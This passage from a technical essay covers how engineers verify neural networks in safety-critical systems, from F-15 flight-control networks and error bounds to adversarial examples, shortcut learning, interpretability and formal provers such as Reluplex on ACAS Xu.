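An appendix by Schumann describes a network whose outputs were so small that its error fell below the software's default threshold before it had learned the function. The software stopped training almost immediately and reported success. A project could easily miss this failure, but comparing the network's outputs with the known values reveals it.

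The specification also required engineers to test how much error the aircraft could tolerate. They had to disturb all eight inputs, for example by changing the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees and the altitude by up to 500 feet, and to double and then halve three of the most important derivatives. In every case, the aircraft had to keep acceptable flying qualities. These tests link the network's accuracy to safety more directly than SMIRK's borrowed 93% target does. The link is still incomplete, because an error of 15% of a derivative's range can be larger than the derivative itself when its value is near zero.

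Good records also mattered. Some of the small networks had large errors in parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft flies, so the developers reduced the range those networks covered. According to the specification, no data exists on which networks were affected, so a later assurer would have to find those limits again.

### Bounding the error between test points

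*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) described the standard for civil aircraft as verifying that no combination of inputs produces an undesirable output. No finite set of tests can do this alone, even if it includes points between the training points, because continuous inputs have infinitely many possible values. But when a network's weights are fixed, there is a maximum rate at which its output can change as the inputs change, and engineers who know that rate can draw conclusions about points they have not tested.

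Suppose a network with one input gives 10.0 at one test point and 10.4 at the next, 0.1 units away, and its output can change by at most 6 per unit of input. At distance t from the left point, the output can be no higher than 10 + 6t. The limit from the right point is 10.4 + 6(0.1 − t). Both limits must hold, so the output between the points cannot exceed 10.5, where the two lines cross. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 9.9, so two evaluations are enough to bound every value in the interval.

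The maximum rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant. To bound the network's error, let e(x) be the difference between the network and the table at input x, and let L be the most that e can change per unit of distance. Engineers evaluate e on a grid that covers the whole domain, with spacing h along each of d inputs. Any x is at most h/2 from the nearest grid value along each input. By Pythagoras, its distance from the nearest grid point is at most

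√(d × (h/2)²) = h√d/2

The error can grow by at most L times this distance, so

worst error anywhere ≤ worst error on the grid + L·h·√d/2

In the braking-force example, the network's four inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output is measured as a fraction of full braking force. A grid of 100 points per input has a spacing of 1/99, and √4/2 = 1, so the added term is L/99. If L is 0.5 and the worst error on the grid is 0.02, the error is below about 0.025 everywhere in the domain. If engineers have already shown that the car tolerates an error of 0.03, they have proved that the network matches the table closely enough.

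L comes from the weights. If the nodes use the common tanh function, whose slope never exceeds 1, a network with one hidden layer cannot change faster than

|v₁|·‖w₁‖ + … + |vₚ|·‖wₚ‖

Here p is the number of hidden nodes, vₖ is the weight from hidden node k to the output, and ‖wₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of that node's input weights. For example, if two hidden nodes have input weights (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) and output weights 0.5 and −0.2, the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45. Adding the table's maximum rate of change to this limit gives a safe value of L for the error.

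This value is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every node reaches its steepest slope at once and that the network rises while the table falls. Zakrzewski's patent tightens the bound by calculating separate limits for each cell of the grid, where most nodes are well below their steepest slope. It also averages the values at a cell's corners, instead of using only the nearest, and compares the slopes of the network and the table there. If the bound is still too loose, engineers can use a finer grid.

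The method does not require engineers to know what any node represents or how training went. Zakrzewski argued that neural networks had a reputation for unpredictability partly because people confused training, which can be unpredictable, with the operation of a trained network, which is deterministic. He concluded that certifying a fixed network should be no harder than certifying a look-up table. Kurd and Kelly held that observing outputs for chosen inputs could not show that a network computes the right function. The bound resolves this objection for networks that replace a table, because it covers every input in the domain. Without a table or another trusted function to compare it with, engineers can still bound the size of a network's output, but they cannot calculate its error.

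The proof is also only as good as the reference. Zakrzewski considered a harder case in which a network estimates the amount of fuel from several noisy sensors. Engineers can still bound the error if they know the limits of the noise, but only relative to a computer model of the tank and sensors. If the model is wrong, the network will be too, and Zakrzewski accepted that the model might also need certification.

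### Inputs outside the training data

The bound does not cover inputs outside the grid. Clipping handles a single extreme value but misses unusual combinations. For example, a braking network's training data may include high speeds on dry roads and low speeds on ice, but no high speeds on ice. A separate check on each input would accept a high speed on ice because both values are within their ranges.

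In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a test, known as novelty detection, for whether an input resembles a network's training data. The method estimates how densely the training examples fill each region of the input space, for example by placing a small bell-shaped curve on each example and adding the curves together. An input in a low-density region is unlike the training data, so the system can warn the operator or ignore the network's output. Bishop demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

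Kurd and Kelly mention a related device, a gating network that accepts data only from a validated region of the input space. SMIRK's second network does a similar job for camera images. These devices help with faulty inputs, but a familiar input can still produce a wrong output. Novelty detection therefore can't replace a check on accuracy within the training region.

### A network that learns in flight

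All these checks assume that the weights stay fixed, but the second network in NASA's original F-15 design was built to change its weights. Mackall and colleagues did not claim to know how to verify that network fully. They suggested plotting its outputs, comparing versions of the program and testing each software module, but said that NASA was still researching better methods.

The next version of the F-15 system relied more heavily on learning. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe networks that added corrections directly to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. Each correction was a weighted sum of products of sensor readings and control commands. The weights changed continually in response to the tracking error, the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended motion. An extra term restrained the growth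 of the weights.

The right corrections depended on what had broken, so no table could list them in advance. The engineers instead looked for a mathematical proof of stability. A Lyapunov proof identifies a quantity, comparable to energy, that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else and always decreasing, so the system must settle. Larson and colleagues refer to a proof of this kind that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded. However, Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification was inconclusive.

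Even a sound proof of boundedness might not have been enough, because a bounded error can still exceed what the pilot or airframe can withstand. In piloted simulator tests, several yaw weights kept growing throughout each run. They stayed well below 1 and had only minor effects, but the runs could not show at what value the weights would stop growing.

The team therefore based its safety argument on limiting what the networks could do. The networks ran on a single processor without a backup, so the engineers assumed that the processor could send an extreme, sustained command, called a hardover, at any moment. The conventional flight controls ran on four redundant computers and could take over. A hardover and the switch back had to change the aircraft's vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and its sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g. Structural loads had to stay below 80% of the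 design limit.

The first safety monitor failed this requirement in simulation. It disconnected the network when vertical acceleration reached 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to a peak of about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never disconnected the network because the sideways acceleration did not reach the monitor's threshold.

The engineers kept this monitor but added a floating limiter, which checks the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. The limiter places a slowly moving window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces allow. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter then slows it, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after a fraction of a second, the conventional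 controls take over. In the simulated pitch hardover, the limiter reduced the peak from about 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

To test the limiter, engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover at a different half-second point in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If the loads in a test condition exceeded 80% of the limit, they flew it only if further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave lower loads. The first monitor still returned the aircraft to conventional control if it left the permitted range of speeds (Mach 0.55 to 0.95) or altitudes (15,000 to 35,000 feet).

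In one flight test, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the system imitated a jammed left tail surface. The aircraft's motion closely matched the simulation, which supports using the simulation to test the limiter. Burken and Larson report that the limiter disconnected the networks 14 times. Some of these may have been false alarms, since in simulation the limiter had sometimes disconnected a network almost immediately after a severe failure.

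The programme's engineers assured the pre-trained network by comparing its outputs with known answers. They could instead limit the harm from a wrong output when networks learned in flight, because the F-15 had conventional controls that could fly it safely without those networks.

### Smoothness and the number of inputs

The grid method needs fixed weights and a known target function, and it is practical only if that function is smooth enough for a grid of reasonable size. For example, the required braking rate, v²/2d, changes faster as the distance d shrinks. At a speed of 20 metres per second, it changes by 0.125 m/s² for each metre of distance when the obstacle is 40 metres away, and by 2 m/s² per metre when it is 10 metres away. Engineers would need a much finer grid near the obstacle, or would have to leave the shortest distances out of the network's domain.

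Aircraft pose a similar problem near the speed of sound, where their behaviour can change abruptly. Schumann illustrated this with a made-up function with two smooth regions and a steep transition between them. He trained a network with two inputs and eight hidden nodes on 656 points. The network's sensitivity was low in the smooth regions and high in the transition, so he advised engineers to examine the transition closely. This kind of targeted testing is possible when a function has only a few inputs and its difficult regions have a physical explanation.

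The number of inputs is a stricter limit because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points. The table shows how long a computer that evaluates the network a million times a second would take to cover a grid with 100 points per input.

| Network | Inputs | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest F-15 sub-networks | 3 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| Braking-force network | 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
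| Largest F-15 sub-networks | 5 | 10¹⁰ | Under 3 hours |
| One network with all eight F-15 inputs | 8 | 10¹⁶ | About 317 years |

The F-15's engineers could have covered each of their small networks with such a grid, but they could not have covered one network that took all eight inputs. They could divide the task among small networks because they knew which variables affected each derivative.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Even with only two values per input, the grid would contain 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Even if a computer could check every point, the bound would be useless for an output between 0 and 1 unless L were below about 0.005. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, two values per input give a spacing of 1, so the added term in the bound is L × (√150,528)/2, or about 194L. Engineers also cannot shorten the list of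 inputs as they did for the F-15, because a pedestrian may appear in any part of the image.

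## Learned representations, from 2012: no specification to check against and no rules to read

Deep networks handle the size of an image by using the same small groups of weights, called filters, at every position in it. A network that can detect a pattern in one corner can then detect it anywhere. A very simple filter for detecting vertical edges multiplies the brightness values of three pixels side by side by −1, 0 and 1 and adds the results. On a wall with an even brightness of 100, it gives 0. Where a dark coat meets a bright background, and the three values are 20, 100 and 180, it gives 160.

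Engineers had long written filters like this by hand. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) notes that a single feature in a traditional vision system, such as a histogram of an image's colours, was often easy to interpret. In a deep network, training sets the weights of the filters. No engineer specifies that a filter should detect edges, but some filters come to do so because edges help the network get the labels right.

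AlexNet, as it is now known, is the network that drew wide attention to this approach in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe training it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. For 17.0% of the test images, the correct class was not among its five best guesses, a considerably lower error rate than that of earlier systems. AlexNet has 60 million parameters. In the version that Szegedy and colleagues analysed, each of the 96 filters in the first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, which can be printed as a small coloured picture. Each filter in the second layer has 96 × 5 × 5 = 2,400 weights, but these combine the first layer's outputs, not pixels, so printing them is of little use.

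Researchers had to work out by experiment what the later layers did. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a way to project a strong response in a later layer back onto the input pixels. It found that features became more complex from layer to layer, and that the third layer already picked out textures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of such work, describes the same progression from bars and edges to textures and then whole objects. Researchers discovered the roles of these features by studying a finished network, whereas in conventional development an engineer assigns each part its role before building it.

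### Writing down "pedestrian"

Engineers can write requirements for a learned detector by hand. Borg and colleagues required SMIRK to identify pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of their size, appearance and upright pose, and added the requirements on size and appearance after a formal inspection of the document. Engineers can test all of these requirements, but each one uses the word "pedestrian" without defining it.

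*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. A specification could say "person" instead, but someone would still have to define a person in terms of a camera image.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows where attempts to specify what a pedestrian is fail. A standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a car may hide someone's legs. Being less than eight feet tall is necessary, but a dustbin also meets that condition. The first condition also relies on "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

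Engineers can still write partial specifications. For example, moving the whole image one pixel to the right should not change the verdict. If F is the detector, I is an image and g is the shift, the requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image I. This covers an unlimited number of images, as a real specification must, and engineers can use it to generate tests or check the detector during operation. But a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" would satisfy it perfectly. It would also satisfy the height limit. Only the condition about heads and legs would rule it out, and that is the one nobody can define in pixels.

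The rest has to come from the training data. The white paper concludes that the dataset is part of the specification and should meet the same demands for correctness, completeness and consistency. Later standards turned this idea into detailed data requirements. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as an adequate substitute for a specification, because it gives answers only for the images it contains and not for every possible input. Success on the training images also does not count as verification, because training adjusts the network until it fits them.

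*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) illustrated the difficulty with a sine wave. A straight line may fit a few samples from a short stretch of the wave well, but outside that stretch it is badly wrong, whatever its slope. The error can't be detected from the samples alone. Similarly, a driving dataset may contain thousands of hours of video but still cover only a tiny part of what a camera might see on the road.

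Salay and Czarnecki conclude that if engineers can fully specify a safety requirement, they should write a program to meet it rather than train a network. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" qualifies, because radar and lidar can measure whether something is there. Detecting every obstacle also detects every pedestrian, so this stricter requirement may make the vaguer requirement to detect pedestrians unnecessary. Obstacle detection would not be enough for a car that had to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

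### The argument, and the objection from expert systems

The case against applying conventional verification to such a network has three premises:

- Verification compares a product with a specification, so the specification must cover every input the product may receive.
- Traceability links each part of a product to a requirement, so each part must have a purpose that somebody can state.
- A learned representation comes from examples that cover only some inputs, and its weights have no individual purposes.

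The premise about specifications is weaker than it looks, because conventional products also depend on imperfect ones. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction. The software followed this definition correctly, but when a car hit a pothole that produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened and caused an accident. The specification covered every input but was wrong for some of them. Still, the designers could examine the definition before they built anything and ask what else might cause such acceleration, whereas a learned detector has no working definition of an obstacle until training has finished.

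Some traceability also remains. SMIRK's safety case traces the top-level requirement down to the detector and the tests of its output, but no further. Standards require tests to cover all the code, so engineers could go on to test every node. Spanfelner and colleagues regard this as nearly useless for safety, because it would show only that each node works as a neuron should.

A more serious objection is that the lack of a specification cannot be what separates deep learning from earlier AI, because the expert system MYCIN had no specification of the best treatment for meningitis. Rushby, who had studied that problem in the 1980s, still considers it important. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides on AI for aircraft, he argues that machine learning's lack of requirements is a problem in addition to its opacity and unpredictability, because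 engineers judge critical failures against safety requirements.

People could read an expert system's rules and correct them one at a time. If a rule-based detector misses wheelchair users, an engineer can add a rule for them and work out which cases it affects, although this may take a long search when there are thousands of rules. To correct SMIRK's detector, the team would add images of wheelchair users and retrain it, which could change any of its 7.5 million parameters and might make it worse at detecting children. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) warn in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can produce a structurally different network even if the data stay the same, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse.

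### Which ISO 26262 methods still apply

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A (lowest risk) to D (highest risk) and recommends software development techniques for each grade. Salay and colleagues reviewed all 75 techniques in the 2011 edition and focused on the 34 that apply to individual software units. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside individual units and connect those units with ordinary code.

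They sorted the techniques into three groups. Some work without modification, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box, as in testing at the boundaries of the input range. Fault injection also works, since an engineer can break connections in a network or change its weights at random and observe the effect. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together. About 40% do not apply at all. One of these forbids using the same variable name for two purposes, but a network has no variable names.

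The 40% figure somewhat overstates the loss, because part of it reflects the standard's assumption that programmers write in languages such as C. Salay and colleagues point out that the same techniques would also fit badly with other mature programming styles. They suggest that the standard should state the intent of each technique, for example "increase clarity", and let engineers find another way to achieve it. But many of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged belonged to the lower risk grades, so the figure understates the loss for a critical function.

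In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki separated the effect of a missing specification from that of an unreadable implementation. For each, they calculated the share of the standard's methods that would remain usable, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones.

| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
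| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Expert systems fit the first row because engineers could read their rules. The F-15's pre-trained network fits the second because engineers had tables of correct values and could test it thoroughly without reading it. A deep network that recognises pedestrians has neither readable rules nor a specification to check against, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. The percentages measure how many of one standard's methods still apply, not how safe the product is, but they are enough to answer the objection from expert systems, because expert systems and small networks each had one of these supports to make up for lacking the other.

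### Small changes that reverse the answer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network could be right about a photograph and wrong about a nearly identical copy. Let x be an image that classifier f labels correctly, and let l be some wrong label. They looked for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l

with every pixel of x + r still in the permitted range from 0 to 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a search procedure that approximates it. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. People could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet classified each altered picture in their published examples as an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

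Random noise reduces accuracy far less than changes chosen by the search procedure. In tests with handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while much smaller changes chosen by the procedure reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another trained on different images. The researchers divided 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained a network on each. They took adversarial examples made for the first network, enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, and gave them to the second. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. This matters for any design that relies on two separately trained networks to catch each other's mistakes.

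*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect mainly to networks' largely linear behavior. As a made-up example, suppose an output is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum, the output rises by 150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is √150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 0.03. With only eight inputs and the same weights, even the worst choice of directions changes the output by less than 0.001. With enough inputs, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output, and testing with random noise will almost never find the combination that does this.

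Expert systems could also give very different answers to similar inputs, and Rushby had advised testers to vary each test case slightly. To follow that advice for an image network, testers must deliberately search for the worst variation. The network's sensitivity to small changes also weakens the evidence from tests between training points, which the F-15's engineers had relied on, because a correct answer at one point does little to show that answers at nearby points are correct.

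Szegedy and colleagues also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. Multiplying the figures for the eight layers gives an upper limit of about 790,000 for the whole network, leaving aside any normalisation steps between layers. They stress that a small limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Later researchers developed much tighter proofs of robustness for particular images.

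Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie close to almost every image yet be so improbable that they hardly ever occur by chance, but said they did not know how often such examples occur. The experiments therefore do not give a failure rate for ordinary driving, when nobody is attacking the car.

### Accidental cues and equally accurate networks

A network can also fail on ordinary images because it learned to rely on the wrong features in its training data. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on these ink marks. The marks were good evidence within the dataset, so using them would improve the network's score on ordinary tests. In a clinic, a doctor using the network to help judge a lesion would not have drawn the marks yet.

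In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) consider many of deep learning's problems to be symptoms of a tendency to rely on accidental cues, and note that psychologists and educators know similar problems in animals and people. A carelessly written expert system might also have relied on such a cue, with a rule like "if there is ink around the lesion, it is malignant", but a dermatologist would have crossed the rule out on first reading.

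*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that better data would be enough to solve the problem. If misleading data were the whole explanation, networks trained in the same way on the same data should share the same faults. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance choices in training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and ran the final stage of its training 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the copies on ordinary images, artificially degraded images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

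The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between them in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

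On ordinary images, the copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate. On pixelated images, their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two copies also disagreed on about 16% of ordinary images, so they made different mistakes despite their similar scores. BiT was much more accurate on every test, which suggests that larger networks and more data help. But its copies still varied, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than ResNet-50's.

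D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. Which network the engineers get then depends on choices unrelated to safety. They found this problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten versions varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. A similar experiment with skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied between versions for several skin types, but the variation seemed larger than chance would produce for only one of them.

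Safety evidence for one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next. Once engineers fix the weights, they can test that version on pixelated images or a new camera, but they cannot assume that the next version will pass just because it uses the same data and has the same overall accuracy. They also need to think of the relevant conditions in advance. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for each required behaviour separately, but this means stating each requirement, which is close to writing the missing specification.

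### Can anyone read the network?

If people could follow a pedestrian detector's reasoning, they might manage without a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert on pedestrians, so a reviewer could recognise bad logic without a document that defines good logic. They add that a safety case cannot rely on programs that learn to produce the kind of explanation a person would give for a decision. Such an explanation may be easy to understand, but it need not describe what the network actually computed.

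Early attempts to interpret image networks usually examined one node at a time. A researcher would find the images that activated the node most strongly and look for something they shared. If the images all contained wheels, the node appeared to be a wheel detector. Szegedy and colleagues tested this method by replacing the single node with a random mixture of all the nodes in its layer. The images that activated the mixture most strongly seemed to have just as much in common, both for handwritten digits and for AlexNet's photographs. A convincing theme is therefore poor evidence that a node is a separate part with its own function. A related weakness, according to the 2018 review, is that the interpretation usually depends on the visual judgement of the people who invented the method.

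If single nodes are not the right units, researchers can search for mixtures that are. One way to do this is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. SMIRK's autoencoder squeezes an image into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder usually does the opposite and describes a layer's activations with a longer list of features, but it allows only a few of them to be active at once. If a is the list of activations, sᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the mixture of nodes that represents it, the reconstruction is

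â = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

In a common version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by examining the images that activate it. They can test the label by setting the feature's strength to zero, running the rest of the network on the altered activations, and checking whether the output changes.

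Suppose an assurer applied this method to the skin-lesion network and found a feature that was active on ink marks. If removing the feature changed many diagnoses from malignant to benign, the assurer would have good evidence of a fault. That evidence would come from intervening in the network, not only from someone's impression of a set of pictures. The assurer could then report the fault and ask for new training data.

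The opposite claim, that a network does not rely on any accidental cue, would be much harder to support. The reconstruction is not exact, and the original network still uses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Suppose engineers replaced the activations in one layer of a pedestrian detector with the reconstruction, and accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. The features would have missed something that mattered in at least 3% of the test images, which is far too many for an argument about rare failures. The list of features also depends on the images used to train the autoencoder, so it may not cover an unusual scene. Because the labels apply to one set of weights, engineers would have to check them again after retraining the network.

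Engineers can instead choose a more readable model before training. Salay and Czarnecki mention the Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as connected parts and which others have used successfully to detect pedestrians. Reviewers can inspect and dispute this structure as they could a rule, but the model still learns from examples what a leg looks like in pixels.

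## Larger networks, from 2017: the limits of formal proof and structural coverage

Engineers can prove properties of a network's outputs without knowing what its nodes represent. They had done so for small networks by bounding the error between grid points, but the number of grid points grows too fast for this to work on most larger networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a method that analyzes the nodes directly, without a grid. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

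### Proving properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified avionics hardware has limited memory. They then trained 45 networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

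Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the system could still give wrong advice in situations that fell between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and used Reluplex to search for inputs that violated each one. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property holds for every input it covers. The table gives seven of the ten properties.

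| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
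| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The other three properties each concerned a single network and held, after searches of between 5.5 and 50 hours.

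The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the intruder is already far away. The failure in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

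Katz and colleagues could state these properties because every input is a physical quantity. "Near and approaching from the left" translates into a range for each of the five inputs, and those ranges cover infinitely many encounters. Engineers also know the right advice for such an encounter. By contrast, no set of ranges for pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian is ahead".

The proofs cover only the system's advice, so to show that the aircraft will not collide, engineers must also show that following the advice keeps them apart. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had identified safe regions for a version of the system that used a table.

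### Why proof gets harder with size

Each hidden node in ACAS Xu adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the node is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If engineers knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard software could quickly check whether any input violated a property. But each node may be on for some inputs and off for others, so n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

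A network with two hidden nodes shows how provers try to avoid checking every combination. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂

The two nodes are identical, so y is always 0. Suppose the safety requirement is that y must stay below 0.3.

The method that needs the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The upper bound combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, although no value of x gives both.

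A better method, linear bound propagation, keeps track of how each node depends on x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line x/2. Using the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

By symmetry, y is at least −1/2. The range is half as wide, but the upper limit is still above 0.3.

Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If x is at least 0, both nodes pass x along and y = x − x = 0. If x is below 0, both nodes are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0. Two nodes could have four on/off combinations, but x would have to be both positive and not positive for only one node to be on, so a single split on x covers both nodes.

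Current provers usually calculate bounds first and split only when the bounds are inconclusive. After a split, each half covers fewer inputs, so the bounds are tighter and may show that other nodes are always on or always off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to fix the states of all the others. Checking the property in the first row of the table still took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

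The time a proof takes depends on the range of inputs as well as the number of nodes. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. At one of their test points, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any (scaled) input would alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. A wider range takes longer because it leaves more nodes that could be either on or off.

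No cleverer algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty altogether, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. They showed that one can translate any puzzle of a well-known type, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. Each clause in such a puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

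is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not, and a single node can compute the max. A method that quickly checked every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody has found a way to do that. This is a statement about the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier.

Each yes-or-no condition in an expert system's rules also doubled the number of combinations to check. But ONCOCIN's rule checker could divide the rules into groups and check each group separately. A fully connected network can't be divided this way because every hidden node can affect every output.

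### What provers can do now

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the problem by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

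| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system never leaves a safe region | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Estimates stay in range and move in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |
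| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | As above | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | As above | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | As above | 18 of 18 |

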